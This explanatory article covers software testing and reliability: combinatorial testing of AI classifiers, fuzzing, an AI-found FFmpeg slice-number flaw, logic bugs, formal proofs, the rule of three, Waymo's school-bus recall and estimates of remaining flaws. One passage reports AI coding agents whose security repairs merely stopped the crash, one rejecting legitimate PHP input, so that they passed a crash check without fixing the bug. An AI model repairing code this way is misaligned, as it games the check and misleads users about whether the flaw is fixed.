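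In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested image and text classifiers by distorting the input in several ways at once. Three distortions, such as blur, contrast and scale, each at one of six levels from none to severe, give 216 combinations, of which 125 involve all three distortions. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time under one distortion, 80 per cent under a second and 70 per cent under a third, and the effects are independent, it should be right about 50 per cent of the time under all three.

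The effects of distortions often aren't independent, so Arif and colleagues measured the results for single distortions and pairs, and trained a statistical model to predict the rest. Its predictions for three or four distortions together had an overall error of less than 7 per cent, and the method saved 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. However, the model predicts only the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under each combination, not which inputs will fail.

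Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, gave four fairly small models 1,500 questions about photographs. They distorted the photographs in five ways and the wording of the questions in five ways, each at four strengths. They tested all 40 single distortions and all 400 combinations of one image distortion with one text distortion. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred and when only the question contained a few misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both distortions were present.

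Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the questions correctly in their original form and under each of the 40 single distortions. Under 400 combinations of distortions, it failed only about 1,100 times in 216,000 answers, or roughly 0.5 per cent. But those failures affected 155 of the 540 questions, or 29 per cent, and on 37 of these the model failed under just one combination. About 90 per cent of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again, so chance does not explain most of them.

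Running the full grid made it possible to check what a smaller set of tests would have missed. With 25 tests per question, arrays that covered all pairs found on average 53 per cent of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57 per cent for a newer model, Qwen3-VL. Testing the strongest distortions first found 65 and 68 per cent, respectively. Starting with the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail found about 80 per cent for both.

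The arrays did poorly because many failures needed particular values of four settings: the kind and strength of the image distortion, and the kind and strength of the text distortion. An array that covers pairs of values is not guaranteed to include those combinations. Weaker distortions also sometimes caused failures that the strongest ones did not. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly under all 25 combinations at maximum strength, it got 14 per cent wrong under at least one weaker combination.

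Even this experiment combined distortions from a short list, and free text doesn't come with such a list. Kuhn and Reilly noted that covering arrays work only if testers can list the relevant conditions from a specification. Their browser data already suggested that this could be difficult, because almost every condition in the browser reports was unique, while the same condition often appeared in several server bugs. A browser has to handle whatever pages other people write, just as a language model has to handle whatever its users type.

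A tester could treat each position in a prompt as an input and each possible token as a value. With 50,000 possible tokens, covering all pairs of values would take at least 2.5 billion prompts, most of them nonsense. She could instead list 20 features, such as language, topic and tone, with 10 values each, and cover all pairs in about 180 prompts. But two polite questions in French about medicine may get different answers, one good and one dangerous, and the difference may depend on a feature she didn't think to list.

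## Why can code run millions of times without its fault showing?

A test can run a faulty line of code and still produce the right answer. Suppose a car park charges £2 an hour, up to a maximum of £20, and its program has separate code for Sundays. The Sunday code multiplies the number of hours by itself instead of by two, then applies the £20 maximum. The table shows four stays, with the correct amounts in brackets.

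| Stay | Fee before the maximum | Price charged | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 3 hours | £6 (£6) | £6 (£6) | the faulty line does not run |
| Sunday, 2 hours | £4 (£4) | £4 (£4) | the line runs but gives the right number |
| Sunday, 12 hours | £144 (£24) | £20 (£20) | the number is wrong, but the maximum hides it |
| Sunday, 3 hours | £9 (£6) | £9 (£6) | the driver pays £3 too much |

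A test exposes a fault only if four things happen. The test must run the faulty code, the code must put the program into a wrong internal state, that state must lead to a wrong output, and the test oracle (the person or program that checks the output) must recognise the output as wrong. The software engineer Jeffrey Voas called the first three steps execution, infection and propagation.

The chance that a test exposes the fault is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that it has completed the earlier ones. Suppose a tester picks a random day and a random stay of 1 to 24 whole hours for each test. One test in seven falls on a Sunday. On a Sunday, 23 of the 24 possible stays give a wrong number, but only eight of those 23 lead to a wrong price, so one test in 21 produces a wrong price. If the person checking the prices spots one wrong price in ten, one test in 210 exposes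 the fault.

Code coverage measures only the first step, whether the faulty line runs. Testing the two-hour Sunday stay marks that line as covered, but a tester could repeat the test a million times without getting a wrong price. In the early 1990s, Voas proposed estimating how often each of the other steps happens at each place in a program. A tester makes small changes to the code at that place and counts how often the internal state changes, then corrupts a value there and counts how often the output changes. If the corrupted values rarely change the output, a real fault in the same place could easily stay hidden too.

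### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing runs enormous numbers of tests without anyone having to write each one. A program called a fuzzer generates inputs, feeds them to the software and monitors the result. To fuzz a video player, a tester might supply a few ordinary video files. The fuzzer changes some of the bytes at random, runs the player on the changed file and repeats the process, often many times a second. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code run for each file. When a changed file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, so the tests gradually get deeper into the program.

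Nobody could watch millions of damaged videos to check that each one looks right, so a fuzzer usually looks for crashes. A crash is a convenient sign of a fault because almost no program is supposed to crash. Google started OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software, in 2016. By August 2023 it had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, according to *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

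Testers often combine a fuzzer with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Without the checker, the program might overwrite a few bytes and keep running normally. The checker detects the bad access directly, so the test doesn't depend on the error reaching an output. It also raises very few false alarms. Carlini and colleagues credit such tools for the fact that all 112 bugs an earlier Anthropic model found in Firefox were real.

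### Five million runs of one line in FFmpeg

Most large video services use FFmpeg, a library for encoding and decoding video. Carlini and colleagues call it one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world, and much of that testing is fuzzing. Claude Mythos Preview nevertheless found a 16-year-old flaw in it. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

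The flaw was in the code for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring block, but it may use them only if both blocks belong to the same slice. So it keeps a table of each block's slice number. Before decoding starts, it fills the table with a marker that means "no slice here yet".

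Each entry in the table can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, and 65,535 was the marker for an empty position. The program counted slices with a larger type of number, so the count could go past 65,535. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one has the same number as the marker. When FFmpeg compares a block in that slice with an empty position beside it, both entries are 65,535, so it treats the empty position as a real block in the same slice. It then writes outside its memory and crashes.

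Ordinary H.264 videos run this code all the time, so the first step is easy. The second step almost never happens, because real videos use only a few slices per frame. Even if every block in a full-HD frame had its own slice, the frame would have 8,160 slices, far below the limit. The remaining steps would have been easy, since a memory checker detects writes outside the program's memory.

Anthropic does not say which line ran five million times. If it is the comparison between neighbours, and FFmpeg makes that comparison about once per block, five million runs cover roughly 600 full-HD frames, or less than half a minute of video. Even a billion more runs would not have exposed the fault if the videos had only a handful of slices. A fuzzer that looks for inputs that run new code also helps little, because a frame with 5,000 slices runs the same lines as one with 4,000. The fuzzer therefore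 does not favour the frame with 5,000, although it is closer to the trigger.

This bug has a simpler trigger than the one in OpenBSD because it needs only one unusual condition. Someone who read the code and noticed that the marker was also a possible slice number would know exactly what to try.

The marker dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added support for H.264. It became a security flaw only in 2010, when they reorganised the surrounding code, so even a perfect search for security flaws would not have found it before then. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the bug critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Several hundred runs of the model on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other bugs.

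### Faults that never crash a program

More slices would eventually have crashed FFmpeg, but other faults give wrong answers without ever causing a crash. One version of SQLite, a widely used database program, evaluated the expression "0 OR 2" as 2 instead of 1, the value that stands for "true". *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) uses this case as an example of a fault that fuzzing for crashes misses, because the program ran valid instructions and handled its memory properly. Many users would have missed it too, because SQLite treats any number except zero as true. But a program that counted matching records by adding up the results would have counted such a record twice.

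LISA, the tool the paper describes, uses a language model to work out what software should do and to write tests that check whether it does. In this case, LISA wrote a test that required the answer to be exactly 1, and the faulty version failed.

Programmers know what "0 OR 2" should give, but if a program forecasts the weather or finds the best route for 50 delivery vans, working out the correct answer independently could be as hard as writing the program. Software researchers call this the oracle problem. Testers can partly get round it with invariants, rules that must hold for any input. For example, a tester may not know what a compressed file should look like, but she knows that decompressing it should give back the original. In property-based testing, she writes down such a rule and a tool generates inputs that might break it. Anthropic built a model-based agent that writes and runs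 such tests, and it reported hundreds of potential bugs in popular Python libraries.

Checking only for a crash is also a poor way to judge repairs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University had AI coding agents repair 112 real security bugs. Many benchmarks accept a repair if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. The Northwestern team also ran the tests that each project's developers had written for their own repair of the bug. Repairs by the newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61 per cent of the time. One bad repair to PHP, a programming language, stopped the crash by rejecting any input that looked unusual, which also blocked requests that PHP is supposed to handle.

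Unit 42 has published the largest recent count of silent faults. Its AI system, NOVA, read the code of 3,915 open-source projects over two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. A finding counted only after a separate part of the system had reproduced it in a clean environment. Errors in memory use and calculation, which fuzzers are good at finding, made up 4 per cent of the vulnerabilities. If faults that exhaust a machine's resources or make a service unavailable are included, the share is 8 per cent.

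The other 92 per cent were mostly faults of logic and meaning. In a typical access-control fault, a website checks that a customer has logged in but not that the invoice she asks for is hers. If she changes the invoice number in the web address, the site sends her someone else's invoice. The page loads normally, so a fuzzer doesn't detect the fault.

We can't infer from the 92 per cent figure what share of all vulnerabilities are silent, because the figure depends heavily on which projects Unit 42 chose. Memory errors occur mainly in C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves, and only 39 of the 3,915 projects were in those languages. Most of the rest were in languages that prevent most such errors. Developers may also have already used fuzzers to find and fix many of the memory errors in well-known C and C++ projects.

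Outsiders can't check the findings either. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* reports that Unit 42 named none of the affected projects, published no identifiers from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and did not say when it had told the developers. It adds that over half of the findings came from fewer than a hundred projects. Independent confirmation is also desirable because Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this kind of flaw.

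### Twenty-one bugs with known rules

Anthropic has tested more directly how much it helps to know what would count as wrong. Its paper *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. The researchers collected 21 such bugs made public between 2016 and 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, nine were in SQLite, eight in a library that handles PNG images, and four in two compression programs.

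A model, Claude Mythos 5, received the source code from before each repair and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A grader then ran each input on the code from before and after the repair. If the results differed, the model had rediscovered the bug. The model had to work out the rules from the code in the blind trials, while in the informed trials the researchers also told it which rule the program broke.

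The researchers compared four methods. In code review, as in the search of OpenBSD, the model reads the code and tests for suspected bugs. In an informal proof, it tries to show step by step that the code is correct, and a step it can't justify may point to a bug. The third method is fuzzing with the model's help. The fourth, symbolic execution, treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would lead the program to a particular result. The researchers ran each method three times on each bug and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded.

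| Method | Bugs found without the rule (of 21) | Bugs found with the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Crediting symbolic execution with 13 bugs is generous, because the model found them while reading the code and the symbolic tool confirmed only two.

Knowing the rule nearly doubled the score for code review and raised the one for informal proofs from 8 to 21, but it barely helped fuzzing. A fuzzer can generate far more than 1,000 inputs, but if none of them causes a crash, there is no obvious way to choose which to submit.

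The informed trials exaggerate what a developer would gain from writing rules down. The researchers picked the one rule they knew the program broke, so they were also telling the model where to look. A developer with new code would have to list all its rules, including perhaps hundreds that the code obeys. The grader also had the unusual advantage of a repaired version to compare with, which exists only after somebody has found the bug.

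The blind results also varied a great deal between the nine models the researchers tried for code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

The bugs were public, so newer models might simply have remembered them. To check, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs published by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 published afterwards.

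Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. Mythos 5.2 still found five of those nine in code review, while Opus 4.5 found one and Sonnet 4.5 found none, so memory can't account for all the improvement. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the other 12, a higher rate that could be a sign of memory. But Opus 4.5, which remembered none of the bugs, also did better on those 12, finding four, so the nine unrecognised bugs may simply be harder to find. With so few bugs, the two explanations are difficult to separate.

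The trials also turned up 316 bugs that the researchers had not been looking for, all in old versions of the programs. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A language model judged whether these bugs were real, so the total is less certain than the results for the original 21.

*The Bug That Shipped*, an article from the independent newsletter Vagabond Research, describes a similar effect in a less formal experiment. In over 3,000 trials, five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause trouble in live services, then reviewed their own work. They caught the serious problem 13 per cent of the time when asked only for a review, and every time when asked a pointed question. For example, they wrote code that waits and tries again when a payment service doesn't answer, and they judged it sound. But every copy of the code waits for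 the same length of time, so thousands of customers' requests can return in waves and overwhelm the service. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the code at once, the models explained the problem correctly. However, a reviewer needs some idea of where the fault lies to know to ask that question.

### Testing against a rule

Once someone has written a rule down, a fuzzer can use it too. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which a language model writes rules into a program and a fuzzer tries to break them. The fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to breaking a rule, even if they reach no new code. Given the rule "the slice number must never equal the marker", such a fuzzer could favour 5,000 slices over 4,000. On two sets of known bugs, Code-Augur found 34 to 370 per cent more than other leading AI systems.

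A mathematical proof goes further than testing because it can cover every allowed input at once. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, used Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements and wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which a separate program checked. The work exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, took an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer that mostly tries small files would be very unlikely to find it.

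But these methods can only check code against the rules they have, and a rule can be wrong. If a model writes a rule that doesn't match what the programmers intended, correct behaviour can look like a failure. When Anthropic's researchers manually reviewed reports from their agent for testing Python libraries, only 56 per cent described real bugs. A rule can also be too weak. A compression program that left every file unchanged would pass a test that checks whether decompression gives back the original, although it would be useless.

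The software that enforces a rule can have faults of its own. The Linux operating system includes a verifier that checks whether small programs are safe to run in its core, and Anthropic used informal proofs to find more than 100 bugs in the verifier. It also used them to show that the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, could accept a supposedly safe program that used memory it had already given up.

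Other rules are missing because nobody thought to write them. The program lean-zip, which compresses and unpacks files, comes with proofs that its compression works correctly. A tester ran it 105 million times with help from Claude, and jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results. The program's own code had no memory errors, but the tester found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in the code that reads a ZIP file's header, as the blog kirancodes.me explains. The header of a 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the file's actual size, but none of lean-zip's theorems required this check.

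## What does a record without failures prove about what is left?

A tester ran lean-zip 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program's own code. A clean record like that puts an easily calculated limit on how often the program can fail, but it can't show that the program is sound, because there are always inputs nobody has tried.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random from the usage distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that they all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher the failure rate, the luckier she would have to be to see no failures. She looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a probability of just 5 per cent:

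(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

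So 3,000 clean tests still allow a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If people use the system ten million times a day, as they might with a popular chatbot, that means up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the tester can't tell from 3,000 tests. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, she would need 30 million clean tests.

"95 per cent confidence" means that if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, no more than one tester in 20 would get such a clean record. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is lower. Suppose a company makes 1,000 products, of which 900 fail on average once in 1,000 uses and 100 never fail. About 45 of the bad products will pass 3,000 tests by luck, along with all 100 good ones, so about 31 per cent of the products with a clean record are bad.

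The rule also assumes that the test oracle detects every failure and that the tests resemble real use. The lean-zip tester's 105 million runs give an upper limit of about 1 in 35 million on the failure rate, but only for the kinds of memory error the tester could detect and the kinds of input it generated, and an attacker will choose different inputs.

If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. The tester will probably want the fault repaired, which gives her a new program. Strictly speaking, her count of tests should then start again from zero, since the repair may have introduced another defect.

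### Rates too small to test

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this for a piece of software would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take 342 years.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. They considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers repair faults, but these models still need far too much testing.

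They also considered fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system compares their answers. This would make testing feasible if the versions failed independently. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would then both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, and confirming each version's own failure rate would take 300,000 hours of testing. But different teams may make mistakes on the same hard part of the problem, and then their programs will fail together. Showing that this happens less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of running the versions together, so having several versions would not reduce the testing needed.

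Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what can be predicted from a clean record. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another *t* hours without one is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and the engineer would need to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

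An engineer with good reasons to trust the design can start from a more favourable assumption and claim higher reliability from the same failure-free record. Most of her confidence then comes from those reasons, so she has to defend them separately. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

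Aircraft software may well be as reliable as the regulators want. A large fleet can eventually build up enough flying hours to support that claim, but passengers will have been on board throughout.

### How many miles are enough?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In the United States, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

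That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If some people do die, the company has to estimate the death rate, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, and safer cars have to drive further before that many occur. The table shows how many miles Kalra and Paddock calculated for three purposes, using human drivers' rates of fatal accidents, injuries and crashes.

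| Purpose | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than human drivers', given no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show this, or nearly 10,000 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before they put their cars on sale.

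At the time, Google had 55 self-driving cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out at about three instead of 58. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to establish than one of 20 per cent.

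The company made these comparisons itself, but independent researchers have found something similar. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million miles and gives a rate of injury crashes 81 per cent below that of human drivers. There is therefore good evidence that the cars are safer on average.

### The stopped school buses

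In the United States, drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's fleet had driven 127 million miles by the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). That same month, its cars began to drive past stopped school buses.

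Waymo explained the fault to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included a feature that stops the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users will do, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the older feature then made the car drive on. The fault came from the interaction between the two, since the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

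The cars drove almost all of the 127 million miles before the new version, so those miles were evidence about a different program. The fault also caused no collisions, so counting only crashes would not have revealed it, however many miles the cars had driven.

Even with unchanged software and a perfect oracle, an average failure rate can hide a fault that appears only in rare situations. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 1,000 and wrongly drives past one such bus in 100, which is the rate that matters to a child getting off. This fault therefore causes a failure on 1 trip in 100,000. If the company checks 30,000 random trips and finds nothing wrong, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 trip in 10,000 goes wrong, and it will be right. But the car will have met a stopped bus on only about 30 of those trips, and a car with this fault has a 74 per cent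 chance of handling 30 buses correctly.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then carried on. In October engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and found the cause. The company installed a repair between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

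School districts counted more cases. The district in Austin, Texas, documented 19, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November offering reassurance about its updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the repair yet. By late January the district had counted 23, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Atlanta's count starts three months before the August release, so it may include failures with another cause.

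One case after the repair seems to have had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. (Five other vehicles also passed the bus.) A driver or a parent would have seen the same failure as in September, but the repair to the software's priorities would probably not have prevented this one.

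On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March.

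CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's safety chief said in January its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If we assume 3,000 a week, 20 weeks of term would bring 60,000 encounters. If none of them were recorded as a failure, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 20,000, or about one every seven weeks. That would be a great improvement on the autumn of 2025, but the record would count an illegal pass as a success unless a camera or a police officer caught it.

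### How often does something new turn up?

Testers, like ecologists, would also like to know how much they have yet to find. In one survey of half a hectare of rainforest, 102 researchers put in 66 person-years of work and collected 129,494 insects and other arthropods from 6,144 species, and they could be sure they had missed some species. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, uses this survey to introduce a way of applying ecologists' methods to fuzzing. Each input the fuzzer generates is like an animal in a trap, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a particular path through its code, is like a species.

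The central tool is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour. If a fuzzer has tried *n* inputs and *f*<sub>1</sub> behaviours have each appeared exactly once, that chance is about *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. For example, if 20 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the chance is about 1 in 50,000.

This works because any of the million inputs was equally likely to come last. The last input's behaviour would be new only if none of the other 999,999 inputs had shown it, and that is true of exactly 20 inputs. So the last input had a 20 in a million chance of showing something new, and the next one should have almost the same chance.

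If the fuzzer has found no errors, any error would count as a new behaviour, so the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal one. The rule of three is stricter for this purpose, since a million inputs without an error give a limit of about 1 in 333,000. However, the Good-Turing estimate also shows whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviours.

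A related formula estimates the number of unseen behaviours as *f*<sub>1</sub>² / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>), where *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number seen exactly twice. If 20 behaviours appeared once and 10 appeared twice, about 20 more should remain unseen. Another million inputs would reveal about 13 of them, and the chance of something new would then be about 1 in 136,000 per input. A manager can use these numbers to decide whether another week of fuzzing is worth the money.

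Some computer scientists doubt that anyone can generalise from tested inputs to untested ones. Böhme quotes John Rushby, who compares programs with bridges. Engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly from one load to the next, but a program may handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one. Böhme replies that the estimate doesn't assume smoothness because it uses only how often each behaviour occurred. Someone could still invent a program with a branch that runs once in a trillion inputs, but Böhme argues that most programs aren't like that.

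Böhme's *STADS* (2018) provides some experimental support for this. It describes runs of AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the runs went on, even though AFL does not meet one of the formulas' assumptions. The formulas assume that every input comes from the same fixed distribution, but AFL favours variations on inputs that have reached new code.

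Even an accurate estimate describes only what this fuzzer is likely to do next. If someone had calculated it for the fuzzing of FFmpeg, it might correctly have given a tiny chance that the next video would contain 65,536 slices, but an attacker who had read the code could have built that video on the first try. Böhme also points out that the guarantee covers only errors the fuzzer's checker can recognise.

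### Two searches of the same code

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For example, they might catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If they later catch 50 fish and 10 have marks, then probably a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so there are about 500 in all. In general, if one search finds *a* items, another finds *b*, and *m* items appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b*/*m*.

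The security company Forescout has published figures that allow the same calculation for software flaws. Its researchers used Claude models and other tools to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the programs that let devices communicate over a network. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* reports that the researchers confirmed 99 of 312 distinct suspected flaws. Of those 99, 33 were among the 82 flaws already known, and the other 66 were new.

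The new search caught 33 of the 82 known flaws, or 40 per cent. If it also caught 40 per cent of the rest, its 99 finds are 40 per cent of the total, which gives an estimated total of 99 × 82/33, or 246. The two sets contain 148 different flaws, which leaves about 98 that neither search found. Because the overlap is only 33 flaws, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 190 to 300.

The estimate may also be too low, because the calculation assumes that the flaws the first search found were no easier than any others for the second search to find. In practice, some flaws are easier for almost everybody to find. Suppose a program has 200 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and two teams each find half of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones. Each team finds 110, and about 50 of those are the same. The formula gives a total of about 240 flaws, with about 70 still to be found.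 The true total is 400, so about 230 are left, most of them hard.

Forescout's search fits this pattern. According to Help Net Security, it worked best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic, and less well on mistakes of logic or design, such as "random" values that an attacker can predict. The researchers had also used records of earlier investigations to write 32 rules for where to look. Many of the known flaws came from such investigations, including Forescout's *Project Memoria*, which reported 97 flaws in 14 network stacks. The rules therefore probably increased the overlap between the new findings and the known flaws, which would make the estimate smaller.

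The estimate could also be too high if the two searches had opposite strengths, because they would then rarely find the same flaws, and a small overlap raises the estimate. It is also uncertain because only seven of the ten stacks had been part of an earlier study. If the 82 known flaws all came from those seven, nobody knows what share of the flaws in the other three the new search caught. The estimate would be too high if that share was above 40 per cent and too low if it was below. The figure of 98 is better read as a sign that many flaws remain, probably more than 98, than as a count.

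Even an exact count of the flaws would not show where they are. The formula uses only three numbers, and it would give the same answer whether all 98 flaws were in one stack or every stack had about ten. The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate do not locate flaws either, because each gives a single rate for everything the tests drew from.

### Is it possible to run out of flaws?

In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Repairing one of six serious flaws in a program leaves attackers with noticeably less to work with, but repairing one of 6,000 makes no practical difference. Dan Geer, another security specialist, took up the question that year when he proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for newly discovered flaws and then publish them all. That would be a sensible use of money only if flaws are sparse.

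Researchers have tried to settle whether few or many flaws remain by measuring how often different people find the same one. If few remain, this should happen often. A 2017 RAND Corporation study of a private collection of secret flaws found that outsiders discovered and published about 6 per cent of them within a year. Another study that year, which Schneier co-wrote, used public reports for browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were found by at least two people within a year.

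The samples probably explain much of the difference. A flaw leaves a secret collection once someone else reports it, whereas many people look for browser bugs at the same time with similar tools. Forescout's 40 per cent is higher still, but its researchers chose code that others had already searched, and they had learned from those results. The rediscovery rate depends on how similar the searchers are as well as on how many flaws there are.

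AI has since produced much more evidence. *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, says that Anthropic's software found more than 100 bugs early in 2026 in Firefox, which its maker, Mozilla, had been testing for two decades. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 AI agents that helped researchers find 16 new flaws in the networking and login code of Windows. Four were critical and could let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

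These finds show that many flaws had survived in some of the most closely examined software in the world. That favours the dense view, at least for what was there before 2026. But one large set of finds can't show how many flaws are left, because a new method may be finding flaws that older methods could never reach. Repeating the same search on the same code would help. If three equal searches found 100 flaws, then 50, then 25, about 25 would be left for that method to find. If they found 100, 98 and 97, thousands would be left.

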